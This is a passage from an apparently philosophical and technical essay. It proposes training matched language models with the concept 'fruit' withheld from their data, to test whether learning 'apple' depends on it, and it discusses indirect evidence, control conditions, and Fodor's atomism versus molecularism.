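To test whether "apple" requires "fruit", a researcher can train two matched models, one of which never sees text that teaches "fruit".

1. Make two copies of the training text and remove all sentences about apples from both.
2. Remove text about fruit from the first copy, and remove the same amount of text about an equally common, unrelated concept, such as "vehicle", from the second.
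3. Train a model on each copy, with the same initial parameters and the remaining text in the same order.
4. Check that the first model fails questions about fruit and the second passes them.
5. Train both on sentences about apples that don't mention fruit, and count how many each model needs to reach a set score.
6. Repeat with other initial parameters, and with "apple" and "fruit" swapped.

The result is the number of sentences needed without "fruit" divided by the number needed with it. If the model without "fruit" needs 6,000 sentences and the model with it needs 2,000, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that "fruit" doesn't help. If learning "apple" strictly requires "fruit", the model without "fruit" should never reach the score, however many sentences it is trained on. A ratio of 3 shows only that "fruit" helps, as the tens digit helped with the last digit. The researcher should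 also withhold similar concepts, such as "vegetable", to see whether they help as much.

This test takes far more computation than removing concepts from a trained model. To test 100 concepts, with a control for each and three sets of initial parameters, a researcher would have to train 600 models. These models would probably have to be small, and a larger model might learn "apple" from fewer clues. The words for base concepts also tend to be common, so withholding a concept such as "colour" would remove a lot of text and could impair the model's learning in general.

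The hardest problem is that filtered text still contains indirect evidence. If the researcher deletes every sentence with the word "fruit", the model can still read about orchards, juice, and ripening pears and plums. It could form the concept from what these things have in common, without a word for it. Saxe and colleagues' network does something like this when it learns to tell animals from plants, although nothing in its data names those categories. A few hundred linking examples may be enough to connect a large class, according to Lubana and colleagues' formula.

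To check whether the filtered model formed the concept of fruit anyway, a researcher can teach it the word "fruit" after its main training. If it needs only 20 sentences to use the word correctly, but 2,000 for an invented category of similar size, it had probably already formed most of the concept. The researcher could then filter out passages about orchards, juice and ripening too. But this stricter filter would also remove information that a model could use to learn about apples directly, so if it learned about apples more slowly, the loss of "fruit" wouldn't necessarily be the cause.

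Withholding a concept can also change what a model learns instead of slowing its learning. In another experiment, Park and colleagues trained image generators on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and varied how often they hid the word "red" in the descriptions of red triangles. The more often they hid it, the longer the generator took to learn to draw a blue triangle. If they always hid it, the generator drew a red triangle when asked for a blue one, because it had learned "triangle" to mean a red triangle. A researcher who withholds "fruit" should therefore test what the model has learned "apple" to mean, as well as how quickly it learns the word.

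### From learning to lasting dependence

Even if a model can't learn "apple" without "fruit", "apple" may not depend on "fruit" afterwards. An English speaker might learn the French word "chien" as a translation of "dog" and later use it without thinking of the English word. A model could also use "fruit" to learn "apple", then store "apple" as a single unit. To test this, the researcher can remove "fruit" from the fully trained model. If the model can still use "apple", that suggests it needed "fruit" only for learning "apple".

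| | Removing "fruit" later harms "apple" | Removing "fruit" later doesn't harm "apple" |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't learn "apple" without "fruit" | "Apple" still depends on "fruit" | "Fruit" was needed only for learning |
| The model can learn "apple" without "fruit" | The model uses "fruit" for "apple", but another model could do without it | There is no sign of dependence |

Fodor could accept that a model has to learn "fruit" before "apple". His atomism is about what it is to have a concept, and the order of learning might show only that this kind of network can't acquire "apple" any other way. A molecularist would find it harder to accept that a model had learned to use "apple" normally without forming any concept of fruit, because "fruit" could then hardly be part of what "apple" means. To show that the model had no concept of fruit, the researcher would have to rule out its having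 formed one from indirect evidence.
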